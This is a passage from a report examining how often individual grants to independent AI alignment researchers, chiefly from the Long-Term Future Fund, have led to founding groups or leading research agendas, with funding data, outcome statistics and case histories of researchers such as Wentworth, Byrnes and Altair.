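# Independent grant-funded researchers as a path to leading alignment agendas

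## What is a grant-funded independent alignment researcher, and who pays for one?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and how to notice when they pursue something else. Part of it is conceptual research, which deals with definitions, arguments and theory, and which experiments can seldom confirm or refute. An example is Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda, which approaches alignment through the mathematics of learning. The rest is empirical research, which tests claims through experiments on AI models. For example, some researchers search a language model's internal activity for directions that match concepts a person can recognise.

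An independent alignment researcher works without an employer or a university supervisor, usually paid by grants made to them personally. AI companies employ a large share of alignment researchers, and universities and nonprofits employ many others. Since about 2018, a small number of funders have made grants to independent researchers, mostly for a few months at a time. Some recipients later founded research groups or set research directions that others follow, while others ran out of money or lacked feedback or a clear idea of what to work on.

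### What independence means in practice

Independent researchers choose their own problems. Nobody has the job of reading their drafts, and nobody can move them to a better project when the first one fails. They also go without most of what comes with a job, including health insurance, an office, administrative help, and any promise of pay after the grant ends. In exchange, they get more freedom over their hours and subject than most organisations would allow.

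The category has no sharp boundary. Kosoy received $100,000 in 2023 to cover half of a two-year stipend, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on alignment theory, paid the other half. Many grantees work in small teams or keep working with a mentor from a training programme. OpenAI also uses "independent" more loosely, to mean alignment research outside the big AI laboratories, including work by salaried staff in university departments.

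An individual grant pays one named person for living costs and research, typically for three to twelve months. Some are career-transition grants, which pay for study or a trial period before the person can do useful research. In late 2022, Simon Möller received $65,000 for six months to move into technical AI safety by working through a published curriculum and doing a project. Research grants pay someone to work on a question they can already tackle. In early 2023, Joseph Bloom received $50,000 for six months to study the internal circuits of decision transformers, a type of model that learns to choose actions. Many grants mix the two, with "upskilling and research" in the same line of the budget. A career-transition grant succeeds if the person is doing something useful two years later, even in a salaried job and on a different topic, whereas a research grant should produce some research.

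A research agenda is a connected set of problems with a stated reason why solving them would help make AI safe. In this report, a grantee reaches a leading role by founding a research group, setting an agenda that others work on, or directing a team in an existing organisation. Zhengbo Xiang, for example, received $30,000 in January 2023 for 18 months of study and research aimed at an agenda on corrigibility (the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down). A grant of that kind pays for an attempt to write an agenda, but writing one counts as a leading role only once other people take it up.

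Most grantees will not end up leading an agenda. Some become employed contributors, who have research jobs in the field but do not direct the work. Others are still independent years later or have left the field. The rest have no public trace, which does not mean they failed, because funders let grantees keep their names out of the record. Between January 2022 and April 2023, 52 grantees of the largest funder of individuals, who received $1.41 million in total, asked for no public report. For the next eleven months, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues list 25 grantees who asked for anonymity and 13 who asked for no public report.

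### From application to final report

That funder was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), part of a charitable grantmaking programme called EA Funds. The programme grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. The LTFF started in 2017 and published more about its decisions than most funders do, so it is the easiest place to see how an individual grant works.

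An applicant sent in a plan and a budget, and from 2021 anyone could apply at any time of year. The application went to a fund manager, who evaluated applications and recommended grants, often part-time alongside other work. In 2023 the LTFF's managers generally spent three to ten hours a week on the job. They rejected some applications after a quick look, including 153 of the 825 that arrived between May 2023 and March 2024. For the others, one manager usually did the main reading and a second reviewed the decision.

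Zhang and colleagues report that when Gabriel Mukobi asked for $40,680 towards nine months of a master's degree at Stanford, the fund's managers compared Mukobi with the weakest candidates they would still fund. These were borderline graduates of MATS, a programme that pairs trainee researchers with experienced mentors. The managers judged Mukobi better than the median MATS graduate at finding research directions without help. Some of them doubted the specific research proposed, but did not think this mattered much for a grant meant to build skills. Although the fund supports independent researchers, its managers saw less risk in the degree, because a master's student has more social support and lower personal costs than someone doing independent research.

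When managers disagreed, they voted, and they usually leaned towards funding if one of them was very excited and the others were neutral. They reasoned that one person's enthusiasm was a better sign of a potential big success than mild agreement among everyone. A grant can therefore reflect one manager's taste much more than the field's opinion of the applicant.

The manager then decided how much to grant. The usual rule of thumb, especially for people without a track record, was about 70% of what the person would earn in industry, so someone who could earn $200,000 a year would get about $70,000 for six months. The manager estimated the industry salary for similar work in the applicant's location, compared 70% of that with the amount requested, and adjusted the grant if the two were far apart, lowering it more readily than raising it. One guest manager wrote that a person who could earn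 $300,000 would probably get less than 70%, and that a person who could earn only $50,000 might get the full $50,000 or more.

Oliver Habryka, a long-serving manager, defended the 70% figure as a middle ground. He argued that much lower pay would keep able people in industry, while the full rate would attract people who like the idea of a salary with little supervision. A reader objected that academic pay was a better comparison because most of the work resembled academic research. The reply was that professors are partly rewarded with prestige and tenure, which a grant doesn't offer. I find no flaw in that reply as far as it goes, but a 70% stipend is also less generous than it looks.

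Self-employed people pay for their own insurance, payroll taxes and administration, so 70% of a salary is worth less to them than to an employee. Habryka reckoned that they need 20 to 40% more than employees to be equally well off.

Grant sizes varied widely. In early 2023, Iván Godoy received $6,000 for six months of study and alignment research in Buenos Aires, and Rusheb Shah received $50,000 for six months of upskilling. Alexander Turner, who already had several grants and published results, was approved for $220,000 for a year. The 141 grants that the LTFF paid between May 2023 and March 2024 averaged about $38,000.

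The money went either directly to the person or through a fiscal sponsor, a registered charity that receives and administers money for a person or project without its own legal status. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, received $121,575 through the sponsor Ashgro, including a $71,000 stipend. From January 2022 to April 2023, the median applicant waited 29 days for an answer. The mean over the fund's whole history was 54 days, so a minority waited far longer.

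A grant ends with a progress report. In one, Mukobi listed several publications and offers from four of six PhD programmes, and explained that part of the grant would go unspent because the degree would finish in March instead of June. A grantee who did well could apply again. Logan Smith, who worked on finding interpretable directions in language models, received $40,000 every six months for two years. Each renewal was a separate decision, so Smith could not count on the next one.

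### The growth of the Long-Term Future Fund

In 2020 the LTFF had five managers and three application rounds a year. By 2023 it was handling more applications in a quarter than it had in all of 2020.

| Period | Applications | Grants approved | Share approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 211 | 34 | 16% | about $1.3M |
| March 2022 to March 2023 | 878 | 263 | 30% | about $9.1M |
| May 2023 to March 2024 | 825 | 159 | 19.3% | $5.4M paid, on 141 grants |

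Monthly applications rose from 35 in the second half of 2021 to 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first months of 2023, then fell to about 75. The LTFF also paid for meetups, forecasting projects, biosecurity work and new organisations, so the totals are an upper limit on the number of independent alignment researchers it supported.

In the middle row, applications had quadrupled since 2020, yet an applicant's chance of success had nearly doubled. Money was plentiful for most of 2022, but that November the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the field lost a large source of funding. The LTFF raised its standard, and by its managers' own ratings, 28% of the grants they had made earlier in 2022 would have failed the new one. By mid-2023 they had put on hold roughly the bottom 40% of the grants that did pass. So whether someone got funding for six months to try alignment research depended partly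 on when they applied.

Any funder that turns away four applicants in five also creates a selection effect, which is a difference in results that comes from who was chosen or who stayed rather than from what was done for them. If grantees later do well, the grant may have helped, or the managers may have picked people who would have done well anyway. Telling these apart requires the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the grant, and the LTFF's published figures don't include it.

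In late 2024, Linchuan Zhang, who joined the fund in 2022 and later worked on it full-time, argued for keeping it going. Most large funders had minimum grants in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, and others opened only at certain times or wanted a long track record, so someone outside a university who needed $40,000 often had only one place to apply. Zhang also thought it unhealthy that AI companies paid for so much of the safety research on their own products, because a researcher who hopes to be hired by a company has a reason not to criticise it.

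Zhang estimated that $1 million buys about ten person-years of work, at roughly $100,000 a year each. Split between training and research, that would support five to ten people in transition and two to five full-time independent researchers. Zhang regarded this as close to the minimum worth doing. The estimate fits the grants. Shah's and Bloom's came to exactly $100,000 a year, Smith's came to $80,000, and only a few people cost as much as Turner. However, the estimate doesn't measure what the researchers produced in that time. Zhang acknowledged that the argument was not a full cost-effectiveness analysis, and that the same $1 million could have bought 200,000 or more antimalarial bed nets.

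Zhang also described a shift away from beginners. In the early years, talented newcomers had few ways into the field, so grants let them study on their own. By 2024 there were introductory courses, MATS offered mentors, and companies and governments had begun to hire people earlier in their careers. The fund therefore expected to make fewer grants to people just starting out, and more to those in mid-career or with some training. MATS was the main source of trained applicants, with more than two-thirds of a typical cohort applying to the LTFF. Zhang admitted that life as a grantee was often quite poor, and expected that trainees gained a lot from having a mentor and an organisation around them. One reader asked why the LTFF did not leave early-career grants to Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, and fund only what Open Philanthropy would not.

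### Who pays individuals in late 2026

In 2026 the managers closed the fund. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* gives several reasons. Other funders now run large programmes for technical safety work and career transitions, so the gap Zhang described had narrowed. The managers had other work they thought more valuable. The author also doubted that full-time grantmaking gives people the deep knowledge of a field that good grants require.

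The remaining reason directly concerns individuals. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), the charity that houses EA Funds, carried the legal risk of each grant, and grants to individuals were among the most time-consuming and risky. A charity may spend money only on charitable purposes, and it is harder to fit a single person with a loose plan within that limit than a registered nonprofit. EA Funds had already faced this problem by *December 2021*, when its list of grants included one it had passed to a private donor because some of the work might fall outside what a charity can pay for. According to the closing announcement, CEA's constraints gradually began to shape which grants seemed worth considering. The announcement calls this a reasonable trade for CEA and a matter of personal preference, so it would be too strong to say that the law closed the LTFF.

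About $3.7 million was left. A quarter of it, some $0.9 million, went to start a successor at EA Funds, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin. This is now the fund most like the old LTFF, because it reviews applications on a rolling basis and can make small grants to individuals. At Zhang's rate, its starting money would pay for nine person-years. Zhang thought such a fund needed well over $1 million every year, so the new fund depends heavily on what Lundin can raise.

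Most of the other three-quarters was to go out through Lightcone Commons, a platform where several donors share the cost of grants. Habryka (2026) explains in *Lightcone Commons* that each evaluator ranks projects by how much money they should get before the next project becomes a better use of it. Each donor decides which evaluators to follow and how closely. When two donors want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. Individuals can apply, and the platform arranges fiscal sponsorship if the work counts as charitable. Grants that are unsuitable for a charity go through a separate company, which addresses some of the problems that CEA had. In Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, applicants need only describe what they are working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some logistical details.

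Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, more than the LTFF gave away in its busiest year, with another round every three months. Grants to individuals have no set size. Applications closed on August 23, with recommendations due around October 23, and Lightcone Commons has since settled the round and published a report on what it funded. Donors have up to two months after a round closes to send the money, which is a long wait for someone who needs it for living expenses. To shorten the wait, donors can give chosen people a budget for immediate grants, which the next round may repay.

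The money also comes from few donors. Donors had tentatively offered roughly $24 million for the first round, about $15 million of it from two people, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz. Tallinn's $10 million depended on others matching it. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) suspects that both have much of their wealth invested in AI, so a crash in the value of AI companies could shrink the supply of grants, much as the FTX collapse did.

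Manifund, another platform, works through regrantors: people who receive a budget from a donor and make grants on their own judgement. One regrantor can say yes without a committee, which suits small and odd requests, but there is no guarantee that anyone will read a given proposal, and applications are public. The sums range from a few thousand dollars upwards, and the larger ones tend to go to groups. Manifund shows a single regrantor, Joel Becker, giving $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney. *Regranting in 2026* counts *Regranting in 2026*

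The platform's review of its own grants lists $335,000 from three regrantors to Apollo Research in 2023. Apollo tests AI models for scheming and had eight staff by then.

The larger programmes are a poor fit for covering one person's living costs. The Alignment Project, created by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has more than £27 million, including $7.5 million from OpenAI. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, projects typically receive £50,000 to £1 million, on subjects from cryptography to game theory. The bottom of that range is about $67,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used, well above the LTFF's mean grant. OpenAI also refers to projects and teams, and doesn't mention stipends for study. In *Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) calls for founders to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives. That could suit a grantee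 who is ready to start an organisation, but it does little for one who wants six months to find out whether they can do research.

Some funders offer help in kind. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* combines grants with office space and computing for people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco or Berlin. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits on the company's own model-training service, which can be used for experiments but not living expenses.

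## How often has an individual grant led to a leading role?

Nobody appears to have measured this directly. To do so, someone would take a complete list of people who received individual grants and count how many were in leading roles several years later. EA Funds puts the LTFF's total since 2017 at more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, and the fund published the names of most recipients, so the material for such a study exists. But its managers reported results only for some of the grants they chose to highlight, as Zhang and colleagues did with Mukobi's degree. The announcement *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* attributes the fund's record mostly to its managers' judgement and has no count of what grantees went on to do.

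Three sources of evidence are available. A 2021 evaluation assessed whether 23 early grants met expectations, but it didn't measure leadership. A few relevant careers are on public record, too few to give a rate. The third source is a founding rate for MATS alumni, who had far more support than someone working alone on a grant.

### Sempere's evaluation of 23 grants

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), Nuño Sempere examined the grants that the LTFF made in November 2018 and April 2019. The grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched for each one on Google and on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where much of this community publishes, then judged from the results whether the grant had gone as well as expected. He wanted most of the value of a full evaluation in a fifth of the time, so he did few interviews. He also left out five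 grants, totaling $195,000, because he saw a possible conflict of interest.

| Outcome | Grants | Share of grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 26% | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 22% | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | 13% | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | 26% | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | 100% | $803,650 |

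Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did as well as expected or better. They received $325,750, about 41% of the money. Their share of the money is lower mainly because the six grants with very little information were larger, averaging about $48,000 compared with about $30,000 for these eleven.

A single organisation may explain much of that difference. The largest grant of the April 2019 round was $150,000 to CFAR, which runs workshops on reasoning. That is too much to fit in any of the four rows with a verdict, since the top row already includes $39,000 for Robert Miles. If Sempere looked at every grant in the round, CFAR's was either one of the six with little information or one of the five he left out. If it was one of the six, the 41% mostly reflects how little he could find about one workshop provider rather than about individual researchers.

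The success rate is 48% (11 of 23) if all six unknowns failed, 74% (17 of 23) if they all succeeded, and 65% (11 of 17) if they are left out. When Sempere followed up on some of the grants, he found that some grantees had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so at least some of the unknowns were probably successes. He had at first been inclined to treat a missing web presence as a sign of failure. Including the five excluded grants widens the range to between 39% (11 of 28) and 79% (22 of 28).

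Sempere's own summary, "a 30 to 40% success rate", is lower than most of these figures. He said that part of him found it disappointing, although it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few big successes. He didn't show how he got that range. The 41% of money and the 11 of 28 are both close to it. If success means doing better than expected, the rate is 35% (6 of the 17 grants with a verdict). But on a plain reading of his table, at least 48% of the grants met expectations, so the table is better to quote than the remark.

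The main problem with using Sempere's ratings to study leadership is that he judged projects, some of which were not research. Miles's grant paid for videos about AI alignment, whose average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000, and Sempere rated it more successful than expected. Another $50,000 went to Kocherga, a community hub in Moscow. It stayed open, and its organiser reported that it had become financially independent, so Sempere rated the grant as successful as expected. Both ratings seem fair, but neither concerns anyone leading a research agenda. A researcher could also learn a good deal from a failed project and be running a team five years later, but the grant would still be a failure on Sempere's scale.

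No one can re-sort the 23 grants by career either, because he kept most of the individual verdicts private. He shared them with some of the fund's managers but thought publishing them could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, especially if his verdict was wrong.

Even for measuring how often projects succeed, 23 grants is a small sample. With 11 successes, the 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of true rates that could easily have produced this result, runs from about 29% to 67%. That calculation assumes a random sample of the LTFF's grants, but these 23 came from two early rounds, soon after new managers had taken over and begun making more speculative grants. They make up less than 3% of all the grants the fund made, and commenters told Sempere that the fund was already quite different by 2021.

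### The April 2019 grantees in 2026

The other approach is to follow the people rather than the projects. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) lists 21 grants worth $875,150. Five of them, worth $130,000 in total, paid individuals to do alignment research or prepare for it. This count excludes a sixth grant, which paid for independent work on the neighbouring subject of AI forecasting and strategy. Most of the money went to other things, including three organisations, several forecasting projects, a biosecurity meeting and a postdoctoral position in psychology.

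Three of the five grants, each for $30,000, went to what the fund called deconfusion research, which tries to clarify basic concepts before anyone builds on them. One recipient looked to ecosystems and genetic mutation to better understand how an AI system could explore safely. Another wanted to prove what a particular AI system can and cannot represent internally. The third was working on an agenda about values and the building blocks of abstraction. The fund planned to have MIRI researchers judge the quality of all three projects. Alexander Turner received $30,000 for work towards a doctoral thesis, and Orpheus Lummis received $10,000 to study machine learning and AI safety before starting a PhD.

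Turner now has a leading role. He has been a research scientist at Google DeepMind since November 2023 and leads a mentorship team at MATS. MATS's *Alex Turner* credits him with helping to formulate shard theory, an account of how human values form. Other people have clearly taken up his agenda. The same page lists several projects by fellows he mentored, many of them on steering vectors, which change how a language model behaves by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity. Zhang and colleagues record that the LTFF later paid two other researchers $40,000 to turn some of this steering work into academic papers.

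But he is an awkward example of the independent path. In April 2019 he was a third-year PhD student with a teaching job, and he wanted the money so he could spend more time on alignment. He had a university's support, unlike the people this path is meant to serve. And the grant paid for a different line of research, on how to limit an AI system's side effects. Habryka recommended it because he admired how Turner worked, but he doubted that the research itself would lead to much progress on the core problems. The LTFF gave Turner further grants later.

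Lummis is harder to classify. *Guaranteed Safe AI Seminars 2026* lists Lummis as the founder of Horizon Omega, a Canadian non-profit. According to its *HΩ 2025 Review*, volunteers ran Horizon Omega that year, and it organises research seminars, an informal AI safety conference and local events. In 2026 it added a shared workspace for people in the field, which Lummis announced in *Ω Labs is open in Montréal*. Horizon Omega mainly brings researchers together, so it doesn't count as a research group.

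Yet the grant did roughly what the Long-Term Future Fund had hoped. Habryka said in the fund's write-up that he had less confidence in this grant than in any other he recommended that round. Part of its appeal was that Montréal would gain someone who could both organise events and understand the technical work. An evaluator like Sempere might reasonably call the grant a success, even though it did not lead to a leading role.

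| Outcome by 2026 | People |
|---|---|
| Leading role | 1 |
| Founded an organisation that is not a research group | 1 |
| Not checked | 3 |

The other three were not checked, which is different from having no public trace. They may be running teams, working as salaried researchers or doing something else. Depending on what they do now, the share in leading roles is between one in five and four in five. If Turner is excluded because a PhD student isn't independent, the share is between zero and three in four.

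### How little a small sample proves

Checking the remaining three would give an exact answer for this round, but it would be weak evidence about individual grants in general. If a complete follow-up of ten grantees found two in leading roles, the estimate would be 20%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 51% (using the Wilson method, which is standard and works reasonably well for small samples). The true rate could then be as low as one in seventeen or as high as one in two, and a funder would want to treat those two cases very differently.

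| Leading roles found | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 2 of 10 | 20% | 6% to 51% |
| 20 of 100 | 20% | 13% to 29% |

A sample of a hundred grantees would be much more useful, and the LTFF made enough grants to supply one, even though many went to repeat applicants or to other kinds of work. Drawing the sample at random would matter as much as its size, because the interval accounts only for chance and not for how someone chose which grantees to look at.

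The choice of round can change the result greatly. In a later LTFF round that Habryka wrote up, four individuals received grants for alignment research or for moving into it. One of them, John Wentworth, received $30,000 to build a theory of abstraction. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* now lists formalising natural abstractions among the agendas its fellows helped to develop, and Wentworth mentored at MATS in 2022. This looks like another leading role. Together with the April 2019 round, that makes two known leading roles among nine grantees, six of whom remain unchecked.

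However, adding a round because it includes a familiar name biases the count. People who lead agendas are easier to trace than people who left the field after six months, who usually don't have web pages, students or citations. Leaving out the unchecked cases would give an absurdly high rate of two in three for the two rounds. Informal impressions of how well grantees have done are probably biased in the same way, since people remember the successful ones.

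### The founding rate at MATS

MATS is the closest comparison with published outcome rates. Its fellows do research under a mentor for 12 weeks, and most then continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021 and reports that 75% of its alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security. Its most recent figure for founders, from a 2026 call for applicants, is that 10% of alumni who finished before 2025 have co-founded AI safety startups that are still active. It reports that 80% of the same group work directly in AI safety or security.

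MATS has also given the 10% figure in other forms. Ryan Kidd, answering for MATS in a fundraising appeal, wrote that 10% of pre-2025 alumni had founded "AI safety orgs or teams". In another call for applicants, MATS counted 446 fellows and said around 10% had co-founded startups, without limiting the figure to older cohorts. Its examples include Apollo Research, and Timaeus, which studies how AI systems develop during training.

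The rate is an imperfect measure of leading roles because someone can lead a team inside an existing organisation without founding a startup, and a safety startup may not set a research agenda. Counting only active startups also leaves out people whose organisations have closed, even if they led them for years. The rate is per person, so three co-founders of one company count three times. Ten per cent of 446 would be about 45 people, but probably far fewer organisations.

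A founding rate also leaves out people who lead without founding anything. Joseph Bloom, the LTFF grantee who studied decision transformers, later joined MATS, which now describes him as Head of Model Transparency at the UK AI Security Institute. MATS also names a dozen research agendas that its fellows helped develop, but helping develop an agenda is a looser standard than setting one, and MATS doesn't report what percentage of fellows did so.

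Other MATS figures show how much a rate depends on when and whom one asks. For winter 2023–24, MATS reported that mentors thought 16% of the 56 fellows they evaluated, or nine people, could found a new AI safety research organisation. For the spring 2024 extension, which had 36 participants, MATS reported one co-founder within about five months of the programme. A third were doing independent research, and 17% hadn't found a job. Five months is a very short time to start an organisation, so this cohort's founding rate could easily rise.

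Alumni surveys are also weak evidence because people choose whether to answer. In one, MATS asked about any other results worth mentioning. Sixteen people, a fifth of those who replied, described one, and several had started research organisations. A larger survey in the third quarter of 2025 drew 123 responses, and MATS warns that successful and engaged alumni are heavily over-represented. It doesn't report what share of alumni founded organisations, and its employment figures are hard to interpret. For the latest cohort in the table, 94% of respondents are listed at an AI safety organisation and 100% at a frontier AI company. Either the categories overlap almost completely or the responses were miscoded.

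The uncertainty in the 10% is therefore harder to quantify than the uncertainty in the 2 of 10. If the 10% rested on 200 people, its 95% interval would be only about 7% to 15%. More uncertainty comes from what counts as founding and from MATS reporting its own results to applicants and donors. I would read the figure as evidence that founding is uncommon but far from rare among MATS alumni, but I wouldn't rely on the exact number.

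### Why MATS alumni and solo grantees are not alike

The 10% figure is an imperfect benchmark for independent grantees because the two groups were selected differently. MATS made about 120 offers from about 2,200 applications for its summer 2026 cohort, or roughly one in eighteen, compared with about one in five at the LTFF. Different people apply to each, so the acceptance rates don't show which group was stronger, but they are a reason to expect the groups to differ before anyone receives help.

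MATS also gives researchers much more help than an individual grant does. For summer 2026, it offered fellows a $15,000 stipend, $12,000 of computing, a mentor, a dedicated research manager, housing and meals. Fellows also work alongside dozens of potential co-founders. An LTFF grantee received money and usually had to find the rest. The costs are similar, though. Kidd put the cost of each additional MATS fellow at $40,800, close to the LTFF's average grant of about $38,000. MATS spends the money on far more support over a shorter period than a typical individual grant covers.

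The two programmes have also served different purposes. Many LTFF grants funded career transitions, which can succeed without producing a leader. MATS takes people who can start research almost immediately, and now has a separate track for those who want to launch organisations. Someone who finished a grant in 2019 also faced a much smaller field, with fewer funders for a new group and fewer people to hire, than someone leaving MATS in 2024.

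The groups also overlap, so the difference between their rates doesn't isolate the effect of mentoring. Many MATS fellows applied to the LTFF, and Bloom belongs to both groups. In the 2025 survey, nine of the ten respondents whose latest cohort was 4.0 reported receiving funding after the programme. Both programmes take credit for some of the same research. MATS includes sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable patterns inside a model, among the agendas its fellows helped to develop. Zhang and colleagues present the same line of work as a success of LTFF grants to Logan Smith and Hoagy Cunningham.

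My guess is that fewer than 10% of people who received an individual grant for alignment work have founded an organisation, because more of them were beginners and they met fewer potential co-founders through the grant. The rate for all leading roles could be higher, since it would include people like Turner and Wentworth, whose influence came through a research agenda.

A count could also start from Manifund's *Where regrantors give*, which covers 331 grants to 201 projects, worth $5.1 million. It often includes the regrantor's reasons for a grant but doesn't follow the recipients afterwards. Between spring 2025 and summer 2026, Manifund's regrantors made 146 grants, many for organisations, travel or media projects. Some supported individual careers, including one of $32,000 for a three-month move into AI safety research and software engineering. It is too early to know whether that person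 will lead anything. None of these figures include Coefficient Giving's grants to individuals, so even a complete count of LTFF and Manifund recipients would cover only part of the field.

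## How did some grantees come to found groups or set directions?

At least six people held a documented individual grant before leading alignment research. John Wentworth and Steven Byrnes developed agendas while working nearly alone. Alex Altair and Marius Hobbhahn founded research groups, and Alexander Turner and Joseph Bloom took posts in existing institutions. These six were chosen because they succeeded, so their histories can suggest what helped but can't be used to estimate how often grantees succeed.

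| Person | Earliest documented grant | What it paid for | Later role |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | November 2019, $30,000 | A theory of abstraction | Leads the natural abstractions agenda |
| Steven Byrnes | March 2021, sum not stated | A year of work on AI safety and the brain | Leads an agenda on brain-like AI |
| Alex Altair | February 2023, $8,000 | A framework for optimisation | Founded Dovetail |
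| Marius Hobbhahn | February 2022, $30,103 | Nine months of safety research during a PhD | Founded Apollo Research |
| Alexander Turner | April 2019, $30,000 | Thesis work on limiting AI side effects | Leads work on shard theory and steering vectors, now at Google DeepMind |
| Joseph Bloom | February 2023, $50,000 | Circuits in decision transformers | Heads a team at the UK AI Security Institute |

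### Leading an agenda while nearly alone

Shortly before his first grant, Wentworth attended a summer programme at MIRI and proposed research directions that interested the researchers there. He also often posted ideas on the AI Alignment Forum, a public site for technical alignment work, and several senior researchers discussed them with him in the comments. Habryka (2019) cited those discussions as one of the main reasons for recommending the grant.

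Wentworth uses "abstraction" to mean a summary that keeps the information that matters elsewhere and leaves out most of the detail. For example, the temperature, volume and amount of a gas are enough to predict how hard it will push on a piston, so the position of every molecule is unnecessary. Let X be the full detail of one part of the world and Y be something far away from it. A summary f(X) is good enough if P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X)), meaning that the rest of X would not improve any prediction about Y.

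The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that such summaries are usually much smaller than what they summarise, and that people and AI systems would tend to settle on the same ones. If so, an AI system may already represent many of the things people care about in roughly the way people do, which would make it easier to direct the system towards them. If not, a capable system may reason in concepts that nobody recognises.

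Wentworth's second grant, $35,000 in 2021, paid for tools to test this. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) reports that four of the six fund managers gave the application their maximum score, a fifth scored it lower, and the sixth didn't score it. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher serving as a guest manager, wrote up the decision. He especially liked an earlier post in which Wentworth argued that a trained model might be aligned "by default", because it would pick up the same abstractions people use. Hubinger did not expect the new work to change his mind much on that question, but he would have supported Wentworth anyway, because he thought researchers with a record of good work should have a kind of tenure.

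Two other MIRI researchers, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, were also enthusiastic. All three endorsements came from the institute whose summer programme Wentworth had attended, so they are weaker evidence of quality than three unconnected reviews would be. But they show that people able to criticise the work in detail were reading it.

*April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists a third grant to Wentworth, of $180,000 in September 2022, for a year of research on applications of natural abstraction. By then he was one of seven mentors at MATS. That same month, the fund gave David Hahnemann and Luan Ademi $26,342 to spend six months on modularity, the way some systems divide into nearly separate parts. They treated it as a subproblem of selection theorems, a programme Wentworth had proposed to work out what structures training or evolution tends to produce. The fund was therefore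 paying other people to work on his questions a little under three years after his first grant. By early 2023 he was also giving references for other applicants, including a four-person team that received $167,480.

Steven Byrnes started further from the field. On his website, he lists a physics PhD from Berkeley, a postdoc at Harvard, and six years as a physicist at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory in the Boston area. He began blogging about AI safety as a hobby in 2019, fitting it around his job and children.

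Byrnes's first grant paid for a year of full-time work from March 2021. He wrote that it came "out of the blue", and thanked Beth Barnes and a donor lottery run by the Centre for Effective Altruism. In a donor lottery, several people pool their donations and one of them, chosen at random, decides where all the money goes. Barnes was funding several researchers with quite different interests. Byrnes's blog probably drew her attention, though he also had a written research proposal. A single donor could choose to fund an unusual subject without needing a committee to agree.

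Byrnes studied how the human brain works and what that means for AI safety. He thinks that most of human intelligence comes from one large learning algorithm centred on the cortex, and that someone will eventually copy or reinvent it. Such an AI system would learn partly from a reward function, which scores what happens to it as good or bad. Its developers would have to write that function, and Byrnes doesn't think anyone yet knows how to write one that would keep the system safe once it became very capable. One of his approaches is to work out how the brain produces social instincts such as compassion, and whether something similar could be built into an AI system.

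This is a bet on a kind of AI that doesn't exist yet. At the end of 2025, Byrnes still guessed that language models would level off before reaching what he counts as general intelligence, and they have kept improving quickly since. But he also argues that someone should prepare for brain-like AI even if it isn't the most likely outcome, an argument that doesn't depend on language models leveling off.

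Byrnes got most of his feedback from readers. In a comment on Manifund, he said he couldn't have entered the field without LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, whose comment threads he found far more productive than others online. He had often considered submitting his safety ideas to peer-reviewed journals but decided against it each time. In 2025 a colleague, Seth Herd, caught a mistake in one draft, which led Byrnes to rethink and rewrite it.

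In September 2022, eighteen months after Byrnes went full-time, the LTFF gave Gunnar Zarncke $16,600 to reverse-engineer human social instincts by implementing Byrnes's model. The grant is clear evidence that someone else took up the agenda, although on a small scale. The Astera Institute, a private research funder, began supporting Byrnes in August 2022, so he no longer had to apply for one short grant after another. He was still a research fellow there in August 2026 and was publishing regularly. He has many more readers than collaborators, which makes his influence harder to measure than that of someone with a staff.

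Vanessa Kosoy is a similar case but doesn't belong among the six. The Long-Term Future Fund's *November 2020* (2020) includes $100,000 for her learning-theoretic agenda, which she had already published, so the grant helped her continue it. At least one other person was preparing to work on part of the agenda by July 2022, when Viktoria Malyasova received $4,400 to study infra-Bayesianism, a theory of reasoning under uncertainty from Kosoy's work, before starting at MATS.

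### Founding an organisation

Alex Altair's first year looked much less promising than Wentworth's or Byrnes's. At the start of 2022 he had just finished a programming retreat and expected to go back to software engineering. He had studied maths and physics at university but dropped out twice. He then took an introductory course on AI safety and chose an ambitious final project: working out what optimisation is. He planned to spend four weeks on it, but was still working on it at the end of the year.

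An optimiser is, roughly, something that pushes the world towards outcomes that would be unlikely by chance. One existing measure of optimisation is based on the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. If only one in 1,024 is, the optimiser has exerted 10 bits of optimisation, because 1,024 is 2^10. Altair wanted to combine this measure with two related ideas and write out all the equations.

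In *My first year in AI alignment*, Altair says he had no research partner, no mentor, and nobody he regularly talked to about the work. He thought this was partly his own fault. People who heard him explain his ideas found no serious mistakes, but nobody told him they could use the ideas in their own research. He hadn't proved a theorem all year. In December he tried applying the framework to other alignment problems, got no clear result, and counted that as some evidence against it.

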